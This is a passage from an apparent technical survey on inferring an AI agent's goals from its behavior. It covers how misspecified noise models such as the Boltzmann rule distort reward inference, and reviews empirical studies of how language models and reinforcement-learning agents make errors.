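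A distance of 0 means two rewards rank all policies alike, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards, whose vectors are at right angles, are about 0.71 apart, and a reward that makes all policies equally good is 0.5 from any reward that doesn't. If the agent faces the three options repeatedly, the reward of 3, 2 and 0 is 0.19 from the reward of 3, 1 and 0, and 0.65 from the reward of 3, 0 and 2. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from optimizing one reward in place of the other.

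| What the investigator gets wrong | Worst-case distance from the true reward |
|---|---|
| β, or the weight on entropy, by any amount | 0 |
| The discount factor, by any amount | At least 0.5 |
| The dynamics, by any amount | At least 0.5 |
| The agent's action probabilities, by any small amount | 1 |

An error of 0.01 in the discount factor can have a large effect because nothing limits the size of the rewards. In the fork example, where the small prize was worth 5 and the coin on the ledge 10, suppose the true discount factor is 0.9 but the investigator assumes 0.89. One reward that fits the behavior gives 890.1 for stepping onto the ledge, −990 for taking the coin and −1,000 for dropping down. With a discount factor of 0.89, going left is worth 890.1 − 881.1 = 9, as it should be. With 0.9, it is worth −0.9, so an agent with the inferred reward would take the small prize instead.

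The last row of the table comes from a general condition. A model is robust to small changes in behavior only if very different rewards always lead to clearly different policies. Skalse and Abate prove that no model whose predictions vary continuously with the reward meets this condition, including the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models. For example, at β = 1, a Boltzmann agent that prefers left by 0.01 goes left 50.25% of the time, and one that prefers right by 0.01 goes left 49.75% of the time. A change in behavior of half a percentage point is therefore enough to reverse the inferred preference.

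Requiring the rewards to have a fixed length doesn't rule out agents that barely care about their options, which may seem like unfair test cases. A reward can contain large numbers that cancel out through shaping and leave almost no difference in value between the options.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* combines these results with earlier work on identifiability and argues that they apply beyond the standard models. Suppose a model's predictions vary continuously with the reward but don't depend on its scale. Shrinking any reward toward zero then leaves the predicted behavior unchanged, so the model must predict the same behavior for every reward as for a reward of zero. A useful continuous model must therefore depend on scale, and the article concludes that many other models will probably tolerate a wrong noise strength. It also proves that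 even a correct model can't guarantee a good result when the inferred reward is used in an environment with a different discount factor or different dynamics, where the worst-case distance is 1.

All of these results assume the agent discounts the future at a constant rate. People seem to discount hyperbolically, which means they are especially impatient about the near future. Skalse and Abate, in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that the behavior of such agents generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

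### When a better model guarantees a better goal

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, describe the reward by a few parameters θ, such as the value of a prize, and choose the θ that makes the observed actions most likely. They measure the error in the goal as the squared distance between the inferred and true θ, and the error in the model as the KL divergence between the agent's real action probabilities and those the model predicts.

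Their first theorem covers continuous actions, such as a pilot's choice of thrust. For any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is an agent within that limit for which the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible. Every observed action is also the one this agent was most likely to take.

To construct such an agent, Hong and colleagues start with the assumed model and make the agent much more likely to choose the exact actions in the data. In one example, the agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether it prefers low or high numbers. The real agent prefers low numbers, but it is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a particular interval near 1. If that interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the agent picks from it only about 3 times in 10,000, so the model still predicts its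 overall behavior almost exactly. But if the only observed action falls in that interval, the investigator concludes that the agent prefers high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the observed actions would have to be the same ones the model gets wrong.

Their second theorem gives a guarantee. It requires the policies to be *strongly log-concave* in θ. This means that the log-probability of every action, plotted against θ, curves downward by at least some amount c everywhere. If both the agent's real policy and the assumed model have this property, then

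expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average is over the states that the agent visits and compares the two policies only at the true θ. With unlimited data, the bound requires only that the assumed model be log-concave. At the true θ, the model's average log-likelihood is below its maximum by at most the KL divergence. If the true θ is a distance d from the best-fitting θ, this gap is also at least (c/2)d², so (c/2)d² can't exceed the divergence.

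In test A, let θ be the value gap and β = 1. The Boltzmann rule's curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the better action. If the investigator considers gaps from −3 to 3, c is 0.045 and 2/c is 44. Suppose the true gap is 1 but the agent takes the better action 80% of the time instead of the predicted 73%. The divergence is 0.013, so the inferred gap can be off by at most 0.75. The investigator infers 1.39, an error of 0.39. If the investigator considers gaps from −5 to 5, the bound rises to 2.0, because the curve is almost flat at the ends.

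Log-concavity fails when an action becomes less attractive as θ rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example on a 3 × 3 grid in which going up is optimal when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. An agent that keeps going up could therefore have either a low or a high θ.

They also bound the divergence for particular biases, but these bounds can be very loose. For a wrong discount factor, the bound is

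2 × number of actions × largest reward × difference in discount factors / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)]

where γ̃ is the assumed discount factor and γ* the agent's. With five actions, rewards of up to 4, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the divergence is at most about 670. In the gridworld where Hong and colleagues use these numbers, θ lies between 1 and 4, so the squared error can't exceed 9 anyway, and the bound adds nothing.

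### What happened in the experiments

The gridworld experiments used three 8 × 4 layouts with lava, walls, a goal and a nearer *waypoint*. An agent that reached the goal earned 3 for the rest of the game, and one that stopped at the waypoint earned 1. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time, and the discount factor was 0.98. The investigator had to infer the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Some simulated agents underestimated how often moves went wrong, so they headed for the goal too boldly. Others discounted the future too steeply and settled for the waypoint.

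In Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, Hong and colleagues inferred the pad's horizontal position from 32 candidates between 0 and 1. They ran the inference on 10 data sets of 10,000 observations each. Some simulated pilots misjudged how much acceleration a unit of power produces, and others had not finished learning to fly. In both games, the error in the inferred reward rose less than proportionally with the divergence between the policies, and small divergences led to small errors.

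Hong and colleagues then collected flights from 10 people, using a version of the game with a few discrete actions so that people could play it. Many players misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained one network to imitate all 10 players and treated it as the true human policy. As they moved the assumed model in steps from near-optimal play toward this policy, the error in the inferred position fell.

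This is encouraging but limited evidence about real human errors. A network that imitates 10 people at once averages out their individual habits, and the assumed model was improved by mixing in more and more of the correct answer. A researcher who refines a model by guessing at biases has no guarantee that the changes will improve it. Every experiment also had only one unknown number.

### Why the two sets of results are compatible

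Skalse and Abate look for the worst case over a very wide range of rewards, while Hong and colleagues bound the average error when the reward has a fixed form. This explains how Hong and colleagues could find small errors with a wrong discount factor. The value of the goal was the only unknown, so the investigator could not infer a reward of 890 for standing on a ledge. In the example with the two prizes, the value of the later prize was also the only unknown. Assuming a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9 changed its inferred value from 10 to 3.9, but assuming 0.91 would have changed it only to 9.0.

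The two groups also disagree about which errors are large. The table shows how their measures score two mistakes about a choice between two options.

| True gap | Inferred gap | Squared error | Skalse and Abate's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0004 | 1 |

The first mistake doesn't change which option to choose. The second reverses the preference, but the reversal matters only if the stakes are as low as in the data. Hong and colleagues compared parameters because they don't know where someone will use the inferred reward, and some environments amplify small errors. Skalse and Abate support that concern by proving that a reward may not carry over to new environments.

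An investigator can check some of these assumptions before observing the agent. If the goal has only one or two unknown numbers, the investigator can easily compute the model's predictions over the whole range, look for places where the log-probability curve is flat or turns back up, and check whether distant values of θ predict nearly the same behavior. The investigator can also repeat the inference with several discount factors and see whether the conclusion changes. The developer of a trained network usually knows the discount factor and dynamics used in training, although the network may have learned something different.

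Other assumptions are harder to check. Hong and colleagues assume that an investigator using the correct model would infer exactly the true θ from the data, so their bound leaves out ordinary sampling error. The bound also depends on the divergence at the true θ. The investigator doesn't know the true θ, so estimating this divergence requires tasks where the agent's goal is known. Restricting the form of the reward removes the extreme cases only if the true goal has that form.

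### Choosing between a few goals

Neither theory fully applies when an investigator compares the coin goal with the rightward goal, because the investigator isn't estimating a number. Skalse and Abate show that their framework also works for a restricted set of rewards, and that restriction can remove the examples behind their negative results. However, the framework requires at least one candidate to match the agent's behavior exactly. With β fixed at 1, the agent would step right in test A 27% of the time under one goal and 73% under the other. If it does so 35% of the time, neither goal matches, and the framework gives no answer.

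Restricting the candidates also removes the protection against a wrong β. Without the restriction, the investigator can make up for a wrong β by inferring a rescaled version of the true reward, but a short list of fixed rewards doesn't include that version. This is why, in an earlier example, assuming β = 1 for an optimal agent made 20 correct steps favor the wrong goal by about 750 to 1.

Hong and colleagues' bound doesn't apply either, because there is no curve between two separate goals. With enough independent observations, Bayes' rule favors the goal whose predictions have the smaller KL divergence from the agent's real behavior. In test A at β = 1, the dividing line is stepping right 50% of the time. If a habit makes an agent with the coin goal step right 49% of the time, 500 steps will typically favor the coin goal by about 22,000 to 1. At 51%, they will typically favor the rightward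 goal by the same amount.

The dividing line depends on the model. If the investigator gives the coin goal a gap of 10 and leaves the rightward goal's gap at 1, the line falls to 12% rightward steps. An agent with the coin goal that stepped right only 15% of the time would then look like one with the rightward goal. Investigators can compute this line for any pair of goals before running a test, but they need evidence about the agent's real error rate to predict which side it will fall on.

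## Checking whether a trained network's errors fit the model

We can use tasks with a known goal both to estimate β and to check whether the agent's mistakes have the form that the behavioral model predicts. A model that fails this check deserves little trust in a test where the goal is unknown.

### What to compare

The investigator first sorts the choices by value gap and counts how often the agent takes the better option at each gap. With two options and β = 1, the Boltzmann rule predicts 50% at a gap of 0, 73% at 1, 88% at 2 and 98% at 4. A different β stretches or squeezes this curve, but for any β the odds of taking the better option at a gap of 2 are the square of the odds at a gap of 1. A fixed slip rate would give the same percentage at every gap above zero. At a gap of 0 neither option is better, so the investigator counts how often the agent takes the one listed first.

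Counts of this kind don't separate random errors from systematic ones, so the investigator should also ask each question several times, both word for word and reworded, and look for questions the agent gets wrong every time. Rewording matters because a mistake that recurs with one phrasing may come from the phrasing rather than the choice itself.

The investigator can then change the list of options. At β = 1 and a gap of 1, the Boltzmann rule predicts that adding an exact copy of the worse option will lower the probability of choosing the better one from 73% to 58%, while an agent that ignores duplicates will still choose it 73% of the time. The rule also predicts that adding a third option plainly worse than both will leave the odds between the original two at 2.7 to 1.

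The last check is to fit β separately in several known-goal tasks. Suppose the estimate is 2.2 in one task and 0.5 in another. A single step to the right in test A would then favor the rightward goal by 9 to 1 under the first estimate and 1.6 to 1 under the second, and the investigator would have no reason to apply either estimate to a new task.

### A worked check with invented counts

The numbers in this example are made up. An agent has instructions to collect as many points as possible and chooses between two prizes. For each gap in value between the prizes, the investigator writes 20 questions and words each one five ways, which makes 100 choices per gap.

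| Value gap in points | Predicted at β = 1 | Invented count out of 100 | Predicted at β = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first-listed prize) | 50% | 52 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 66 | 64% |
| 2 | 88% | 79 | 75% |
| 4 | 98% | 88 | 90% |

The agent makes more mistakes than β = 1 predicts. The best fit is β = 0.56, and every count lies within one standard error of the curve for that value. From this fit alone, an investigator would report a somewhat noisy Boltzmann-rational agent.

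At a gap of 4, the agent made 12 mistakes, and ten of them came from two questions that it got wrong in all five wordings. With β = 0.56, the chance of five mistakes in a row on one such question is about 1 in 120,000. Both questions offered a prize of "1 dozen points" against a prize of 8, and the agent took the 8. Two questions at each of the other gaps also had a prize written as "1 dozen points". Without these six questions, the agent took the better prize 66 times out of 90 (73%) at a gap of 1, 79 out of 90 (88%) at a gap of 2, and 88 out of 90 (98%) at a gap of 4. These percentages match the predictions for β = 1.

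The pooled estimate is therefore wrong for both types of question. On an ordinary question with a gap of 4, the agent's choice gives 55-to-1 evidence about what it wants, but β = 0.56 treats it as only 9-to-1 evidence. On a question about dozens, the choice almost always suggests the opposite of what the agent wants. Since the investigator found this pattern in the same data used to fit the model, confirming the explanation requires a new set of questions about dozens.

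### Putting the fit into one number

Once an investigator has a goal and a rule, a natural summary is how much better they predict the agent than random guessing does. MacDermott and colleagues define *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) in this way:

MEG = max over β of the expected sum, over decisions, of [ log P_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ]

P_β is the policy that the maximum-causal-entropy rule predicts for the goal, n is the number of available actions, and the expectation is over what the agent does. If the mouse goes toward its cheese 80% of the time, with cheese worth +1 and missing it worth −1, the best-fitting β is log 2, or 0.69. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for choosing at random, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

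The score measures how strongly the mouse's moves support "seeks cheese" over "moves at random." For the 80% mouse, each move favors "seeks cheese" by a factor of e^0.19, or 1.2, on average, and ten moves favor it by about 7 to 1.

β can also be negative, which describes an agent that tends to pick whatever is worst for the goal. A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80% of the time therefore also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to know how unlikely it is that the agent's performance is an accident, and a mouse that reliably avoids cheese is no accident either. They mention that one could make the score negative for agents that do worse than chance. For comparing goals this correction is essential. An agent that steps right 73% of the time in test A scores 0.11 for the rightward goal with β = 1, and 0.11 for the coin goal with β = −1.

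A good score doesn't show that the errors are random. Suppose one mouse goes the wrong way 20% of the time wherever the cheese is, and another always finds cheese on the right but finds cheese on the left only 60% of the time. Both succeed 80% of the time overall, and both score 0.19.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a 4 × 10 grid with a cliff and gusts of wind. As they made a policy more random, its score fell toward zero. They then enlarged the goal region and scored the optimal policy for each version. The score for the true goal fell, since an easy goal is more likely to be met by accident. But when they searched over all goals, the best score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting of only those squares predicted its route better than the true goal did. The goal with the highest score is therefore not always the agent's goal.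 They computed these policies from the reward instead of training a network, so the experiment doesn't show how a trained network would score.

The result also depends on which outcomes the investigator considers. Any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets a perfect score for the "goal" of taking exactly those actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn against scoring a language model on the text it writes. The measure also applies only to the situations where the agent was observed. The coin goal and the rightward goal would score the same in CoinRun's training levels.

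### Random tokens and random outcomes

Sampling a token from a language model's softmax (the exponential formula that turns scores into probabilities) is equivalent to adding Gumbel shocks to the scores and picking the highest. This doesn't make the agent Boltzmann-rational, because the formula applies to tokens and goals concern outcomes. Suppose a network always gives the token "A" a score 3 higher than "B", whatever the two letters stand for. It picks A 95% of the time, and its choices fit the softmax exactly. But if the better option is equally often A and B, the network picks it only half the time, however much better it is. Buchanan and Foster need their extra assumption, that scores rise in proportion to utility, to rule out networks like this one.

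Models that reason before they act are further from the simple formula. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b navigate grids and estimated its policy by counting its moves over many runs. They didn't use the probability of the move token because it approaches 1 after a chain of reasoning. The randomness comes earlier, in the hundreds of reasoning tokens.

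Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tracked this process in the same model by interrupting its reasoning and forcing a move. The move it would eventually make had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. When they inserted reasoning text from a different decision, the forced move followed the inserted text. The agent's probability of going left is thus the total probability of all the reasoning texts that end in "left". Each text's probability is a product of softmax probabilities, but the total need not grow exponentially with the value of going left, so whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

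### Evidence from one-shot choices

The most direct support for the Boltzmann rule comes from Buchanan and Foster's experiments. They asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios, described by expected return and risk, and to answer with a single letter. For seven of the models, they could read each letter's score directly from the network. A simple fitted utility function that rewards return and penalizes risk explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the gap between the two scores. In this task, then, the log odds of a choice rose roughly in proportion to the fitted difference in value between the portfolios. However, the utility function was fitted to the same choices it explained, because nobody had told the models how much risk to accept.

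The models failed the checks on irrelevant changes. When both portfolios were identical, each letter should have had a probability of one half, but in nine of the 12 models one letter had an average probability above 95%. Adding a third portfolio, worse than both others, should not have changed the odds between the first two. Buchanan and Foster score both checks from 0 to 1. The table converts five models' average scores into approximate probabilities and odds.

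| Model | β per unit of utility | Favored letter, identical options | Change in odds from adding a worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.48 | 100% | 15-fold |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 99.6% | 5.6-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 100% | 3-fold |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.10 | 96% | 1.4-fold |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.04 | 58% | 1.2-fold |

The changed odds contradict the Boltzmann rule over outcomes, under which the odds between two options depend only on those options' values. They don't contradict the softmax, because adding the third portfolio changes the prompt and so changes every score. Buchanan and Foster consider the letter bias harmless, since it doesn't matter which of two identical portfolios a model picks. They removed it from their other results by presenting every pair in both orders and averaging. An investigator who sees each choice only once can't average out the bias,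 and may mistake it for a preference for the option labeled A.

The second column also shows the risk of borrowing β from another system. At a utility gap of 1, Gemma 4 picks the better option 81% of the time and the small Llama model 51% of the time. The scale differs almost 40-fold among models doing the same task.

Buchanan and Foster also built an agent with a known goal by training the small Llama model to have a particular attitude to risk. Its choices matched the target closely. But they trained the model to give each option the log odds that the target utility implied, so it followed the Boltzmann rule by design. Its errors are therefore weak evidence about the errors of an agent that acquired its goal in some other way.

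Economists use the term *quantal response* for choosing better options more often than worse ones, but not always. Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, tested it on GPT-4o mini with a puzzle. Two boxes contain red and blue balls in different proportions. Someone picks a box with a known probability and draws a ball, and the model guesses which box it came from. Bayes' rule gives the value of each guess, so the investigator needn't estimate it. Huang and colleagues ran 400 versions of the puzzle 20 times each and fitted a logistic curve to the guesses. The fitted rationality coefficient was nearly infinite at a sampling temperature of 0, 13.25 at 0.5 and 8.93 at 1.

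They conclude that the model's behavior is consistent with quantal response, but the fit is a weak test of this. The reported significance levels show that guesses depend on the evidence, which many other rules would also predict. They also added a mirror image of each observation, with the two boxes swapped. This forces the curve through 50% when the boxes are equally likely, so it can't show a bias toward the left-hand box. The coefficients don't scale as the simplest theory requires either. If the model answers in a single token, halving the temperature doubles the log odds in every puzzle, so the coefficient should rise from 8.93 to about 17.9. It rose only to 13.25, which may be because one curve hides differences between puzzles, or because some of the randomness came from text written before the answer.

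Other tasks show how models choose between equally good options. Under the Boltzmann rule, they would choose each equally often. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models from 2024 and 2025 with 360 people. In one game, players repeatedly drew cards from four decks and learned from the payoffs. Two of the decks paid equally well in the long run, but one had frequent small penalties and the other had rarer penalties. By the last ten rounds, people drew from these two in similar proportions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro favored the deck with rarer penalties, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 favored the other. An investigator who expected an even split would take this as evidence of some further goal. The cause might be such a goal, for example avoiding frequent losses, or a mistake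 about the long-run payoff.

Li and colleagues also fitted a parameter for how reliably each player chose the option with the highest estimated value. In the card game, all five models were more reliable than people. In a second game, where players bet on which color of box hid a coin, only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were more reliable than people. A single β for each model would miss this difference between tasks. In the betting game, people erred more often when the odds were close, but the models nearly always chose the more common color, whether the odds were 6 to 4 or 9 to 1. The game was too easy for the models to show whether their mistakes depend on the gap in value between the options.

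### When no fixed ranking fits

The Boltzmann rule assumes that the agent gives each option a stable value, so its choices must fit a ranking. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, checked this for five models, including GPT-5.2, Grok and DeepSeek. They showed each model pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which was worse. Each model compared seven principles at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They read the choice probabilities from the first token of the answer.

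They compared each set with three standards. The loosest requires a single ranking that the model's judgments match at least half the time for every pair. The strictest raises this to 90%. The third allows the model to switch between rankings at random. Under this standard, if the model ranks A below B 90% of the time and B below C 90% of the time, it must rank A below C at least 80% of the time, because at most 20% of the rankings can reverse one of the first two judgments.

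| Standard | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| A random mixture of rankings | 13 of 60 |

The last row is the most relevant to the behavioral model. The Boltzmann rule is a special case of a random mixture of rankings, since each draw of Gumbel shocks ranks the options. The 47 sets that failed this standard therefore rule out the Boltzmann rule with fixed values for those choices, whatever the values and β. They don't show how badly the rule fails, because small and large failures count the same.

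A ranking may reasonably change with the severity of the stories, but it should not change with their order. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, reversing the order changed the ranking or broke it. At one severity level, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least serious in the other.

Averaging each model's probabilities over the 12 sets hid all of this. When Wasson and colleagues did so, four of the five models met both the first and third standards, with nearly the same ranking. As with the invented counts, the pooled data fit a model that doesn't describe the individual choices. The models in this study answered without reasoning first, and Wasson and colleagues note that models can reach different conclusions when they reason.

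### Preferences that don't carry over to other behavior

Even when a model's choices fit a stable ranking, the same values may not guide its behavior elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes in four areas, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. They fitted a utility to each outcome, using a variant of the Boltzmann rule with normally distributed shocks instead of Gumbel ones. The 28 fits predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and none scored below 0.889. This accuracy measures how well the fits predict which option a model prefers, so it shows little about how the model's error rate varies with the utility gap between options.

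Next they asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. The model wrote one entry for an outcome it had ranked high and another for an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of three other language models compared the two entries without seeing the promise. Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties, with a confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

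The judges could tell better work from worse. Entries written when the prompt urged the model to do its best won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations. Promising a harmful outcome lowered quality, and those entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no promised outcome. So the models could have written better for the outcomes they preferred, but they did not.

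A Boltzmann agent with these preferences might also have hardly reacted. Suppose that extra effort raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points and that the preferred outcome is worth 2 more than the other, so the effort adds only 0.2 in expected value. At β = 1, an agent that would otherwise make the effort half the time now makes it 55% of the time, which judges would struggle to detect. A model may also assign a low probability to the sponsor being real. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the rankings are meaningless, but it does show that a utility and a noise level fitted to one kind of choice can leave an investigator unable to predict another. Calibration on known-goal tasks depends on being able to make that kind of prediction.

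### Agents that act over many steps

Arghal and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b on a grid task where the goal is known and the value of every move can be computed. The agent saw the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time toward a goal square. They generated 300 grids, 7 to 15 squares wide and ranging from open to maze-like, and ran the agent ten times on each. Its share of optimal moves fell as the grids grew, as walls became denser and as the goal got farther away.

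The Boltzmann rule predicts part of this. With discounting, a wrong step matters less when the goal is far off. In the flat corridor, the gap in value between the right and wrong steps is 1 when the prize is seven steps away and 0.48 at 14 steps, so at β = 1 the share of correct steps falls from 73% to 62%. Walls can also lower accuracy by leaving only one good move where an open grid has two. It is harder to explain why accuracy fell with grid size even when Arghal and colleagues controlled for distance and walls. At a given distance from the goal, a wrong step onto an open square adds two moves in a grid of any size, so the rule could fit this result only if β shrank as the grid grew. A planner with limited capacity, of the kind Jacob and colleagues model, seems a more natural account.

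Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so these checks found no systematic preference for one direction. The agent was less reliable when a grid contained a useless object. When Arghal and colleagues added a key but no door for it to open, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. If errors were random, about half would. In a grid with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, the agent collected the key 67% of the time. An investigator who didn't know the goal might reasonably infer that the agent wanted keys.

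Okcu and colleagues fitted a Boltzmann model to the same network in a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door. They estimated a value for each state from the network's internal activity, set β to 1, and adjusted the values until the rule best matched the agent's moves. The fitted model predicted 45.2% of the moves it had not seen, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions, but only 29.2% of the moves that the researchers forced before any reasoning. The same method did much better when fitted to an optimal planner's moves, so the poor result is probably not just a failure to extract values from the network. They also found three cases where the agent walked into a wall although, when asked, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. Those errors can't come from a false belief about the wall, and a value gap doesn't explain them either.

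### Inconsistent errors on longer tasks

On longer tasks, researchers seldom know the value of each step, but they can still measure how consistent the errors are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, run a model on the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance as a share of total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if the answers are right on average but differ from run to run.

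They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, and some of these models on software repairs and safety questions. The variance share rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so they also compared runs on the same question. Runs longer than the median had a higher variance share but about the same accuracy. Averaging the answers of several runs reduced variance in proportion to the number of runs and left bias unchanged.

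In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The share of their error due to variance fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, a trend that Hägele and colleagues describe as noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

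Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at hard tasks, it will probably fail inconsistently, in ways that don't fit the pursuit of any stable goal. Their finding that the nature of errors changes as tasks get longer is useful for choosing a behavioral model, because a β fitted to short tasks may not suit long ones. Their inference about goals is weaker than this finding.

An agent can have a stable goal and still be inconsistent, as every Boltzmann agent with a moderate β is. The variance share also depends on both how noisily an agent pursues its goal and whether that goal is the one counted as right. In a choice between two options scored by squared error, the variance share equals the probability of the right answer. In test A at β = 1, if going to the coin counts as right, an agent with the coin goal has a variance share of 73% and an agent with the rightward goal has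 one of 27%, although both pursue their goals with the same amount of noise.

The variance share can also rise while behavior becomes more reliable. If a larger model cuts bias² from 0.20 to 0.02 and variance from 0.20 to 0.08, its answers scatter much less, but variance rises from 50% to 80% of the error. For the science and general-knowledge questions, each run used a different random set of worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance may be a systematic response to the examples. Repeating an identical prompt would separate that response from chance.

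Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a further limit. Their tasks have clear right answers, and they believe that training rewarded the right thing. If training rewards the wrong thing, they expect that error to dominate as models improve, because greater capability reduces the other errors but not this one. In CoinRun, the reward was correct, but more practice on the same levels would only make the agent run to the right more reliably.

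These studies are least informative about agents like the CoinRun network, which learned a single game through reinforcement learning. The grid studies used a general language model that follows instructions, and its runs in the grids with keys lasted at most a few dozen moves. The software repairs are longer, but Hägele and colleagues scored them by which tests the finished code passed, so there is no value gap for each action. An investigator could run the known-goal checks on a CoinRun agent trained with coins placed throughout the levels, counting its errors by distance and direction, but a network trained only with coins at the right-hand end may make different errors.

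## Choosing tests when the noise model may be wrong

Known-goal tasks can show how a network errs on those tasks, but when the goal is unknown, the investigator still has to choose test situations before seeing any results. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) explain in their survey *Optimal experimental design* that this requires a statistical model, because rating an experiment in advance means predicting its possible results. For tests of goals, that model is the behavioral model. If it is wrong, it can lead the investigator to choose poor tests and then misinterpret the results.

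### Expected information gain

The most common rating is *expected information gain*, which goes back to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956. It is the amount by which a test should reduce uncertainty about the goal, averaged over the results the investigator expects:

gain = H(goal before the test) − expected H(goal after the test)

H is entropy, here in bits (logarithms to base 2), so two equally likely goals have an entropy of 1.

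In test A at β = 1, with even prior odds, the agent is equally likely to step left or right, since each goal favors one side by the same amount. Either step leaves the investigator 73% sure of one goal. This reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.84 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.16 bits.

The calculation for test B takes one more step because its two results are not equally informative. An agent with the coin goal takes the route past the coin 98.2% of the time, and one with the rightward goal takes it half the time, so the investigator expects to see that route 74.1% of the time. Seeing it raises the probability of the coin goal to 66%, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. Seeing the other route, which happens 25.9% of the time, lowers that probability to 3.5% and leaves 0.22 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.741 × 0.92 + 0.259 × 0.22 = 0.74 bits, so the expected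 gain is 1 − 0.74 = 0.26 bits.

| β | Gain from test A | Gain from test B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.31 |

Test B is better when β is below about 1.45, and test A is better above that. At the switch, both are worth about 0.30 bits. A noisy agent responds only to large gaps, and test B has a gap of 4. A precise agent reveals its goal almost every time in test A, but in test B an agent with the rightward goal still takes the coin's route half the time by chance. Even a perfect agent therefore yields only 0.31 bits in test B, because three quarters of the time it takes the coin's route, which leaves the odds at 2 to 1 in favor of the coin goal. Ghosal and colleagues found a similar switch between demonstrations and comparisons as β changed.

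The same gain can be written another way, which is often easier to compute:

gain = H(result) − average over goals of H(result, given the goal)

The second term removes unpredictability that is only noise. If both goals leave the agent indifferent, the result is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but it provides no evidence about which goal the agent has.

These expected gains assume that the behavioral model is right. If the investigator assumes β = 5 but the agent's true β is 0.5, the investigator expects to gain 0.94 bits from test A. But the test lowers the base-2 logarithm of the probability the investigator assigns to the true goal by 1.7 on average, which is worse than running no test.

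### A test that is confidently wrong

The calculation for test B assumes that an indifferent agent picks a route at random. A network with the rightward goal might instead always take action 1, the route past the coin, when the two routes are equally good. Buchanan and Foster's models similarly chose the same letter nearly every time when the options were identical.

At high β, the assumed model gives each trip past the coin a probability of almost 1 under the coin goal and one half under the rightward goal. The odds in favor of the coin goal, which is the wrong one, are 32 to 1 after five trials and 1,024 to 1 after ten.

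An investigator who does not know how the agent breaks ties can let q be the probability that an indifferent agent takes action 1, and treat every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. The probability of five such choices in a row is then the integral of q⁵ from 0 to 1, which is 1/6, so the odds fall to 6 to 1. After ten trials they are 11 to 1. The evidence still favors the wrong conclusion, but it accumulates much more slowly.

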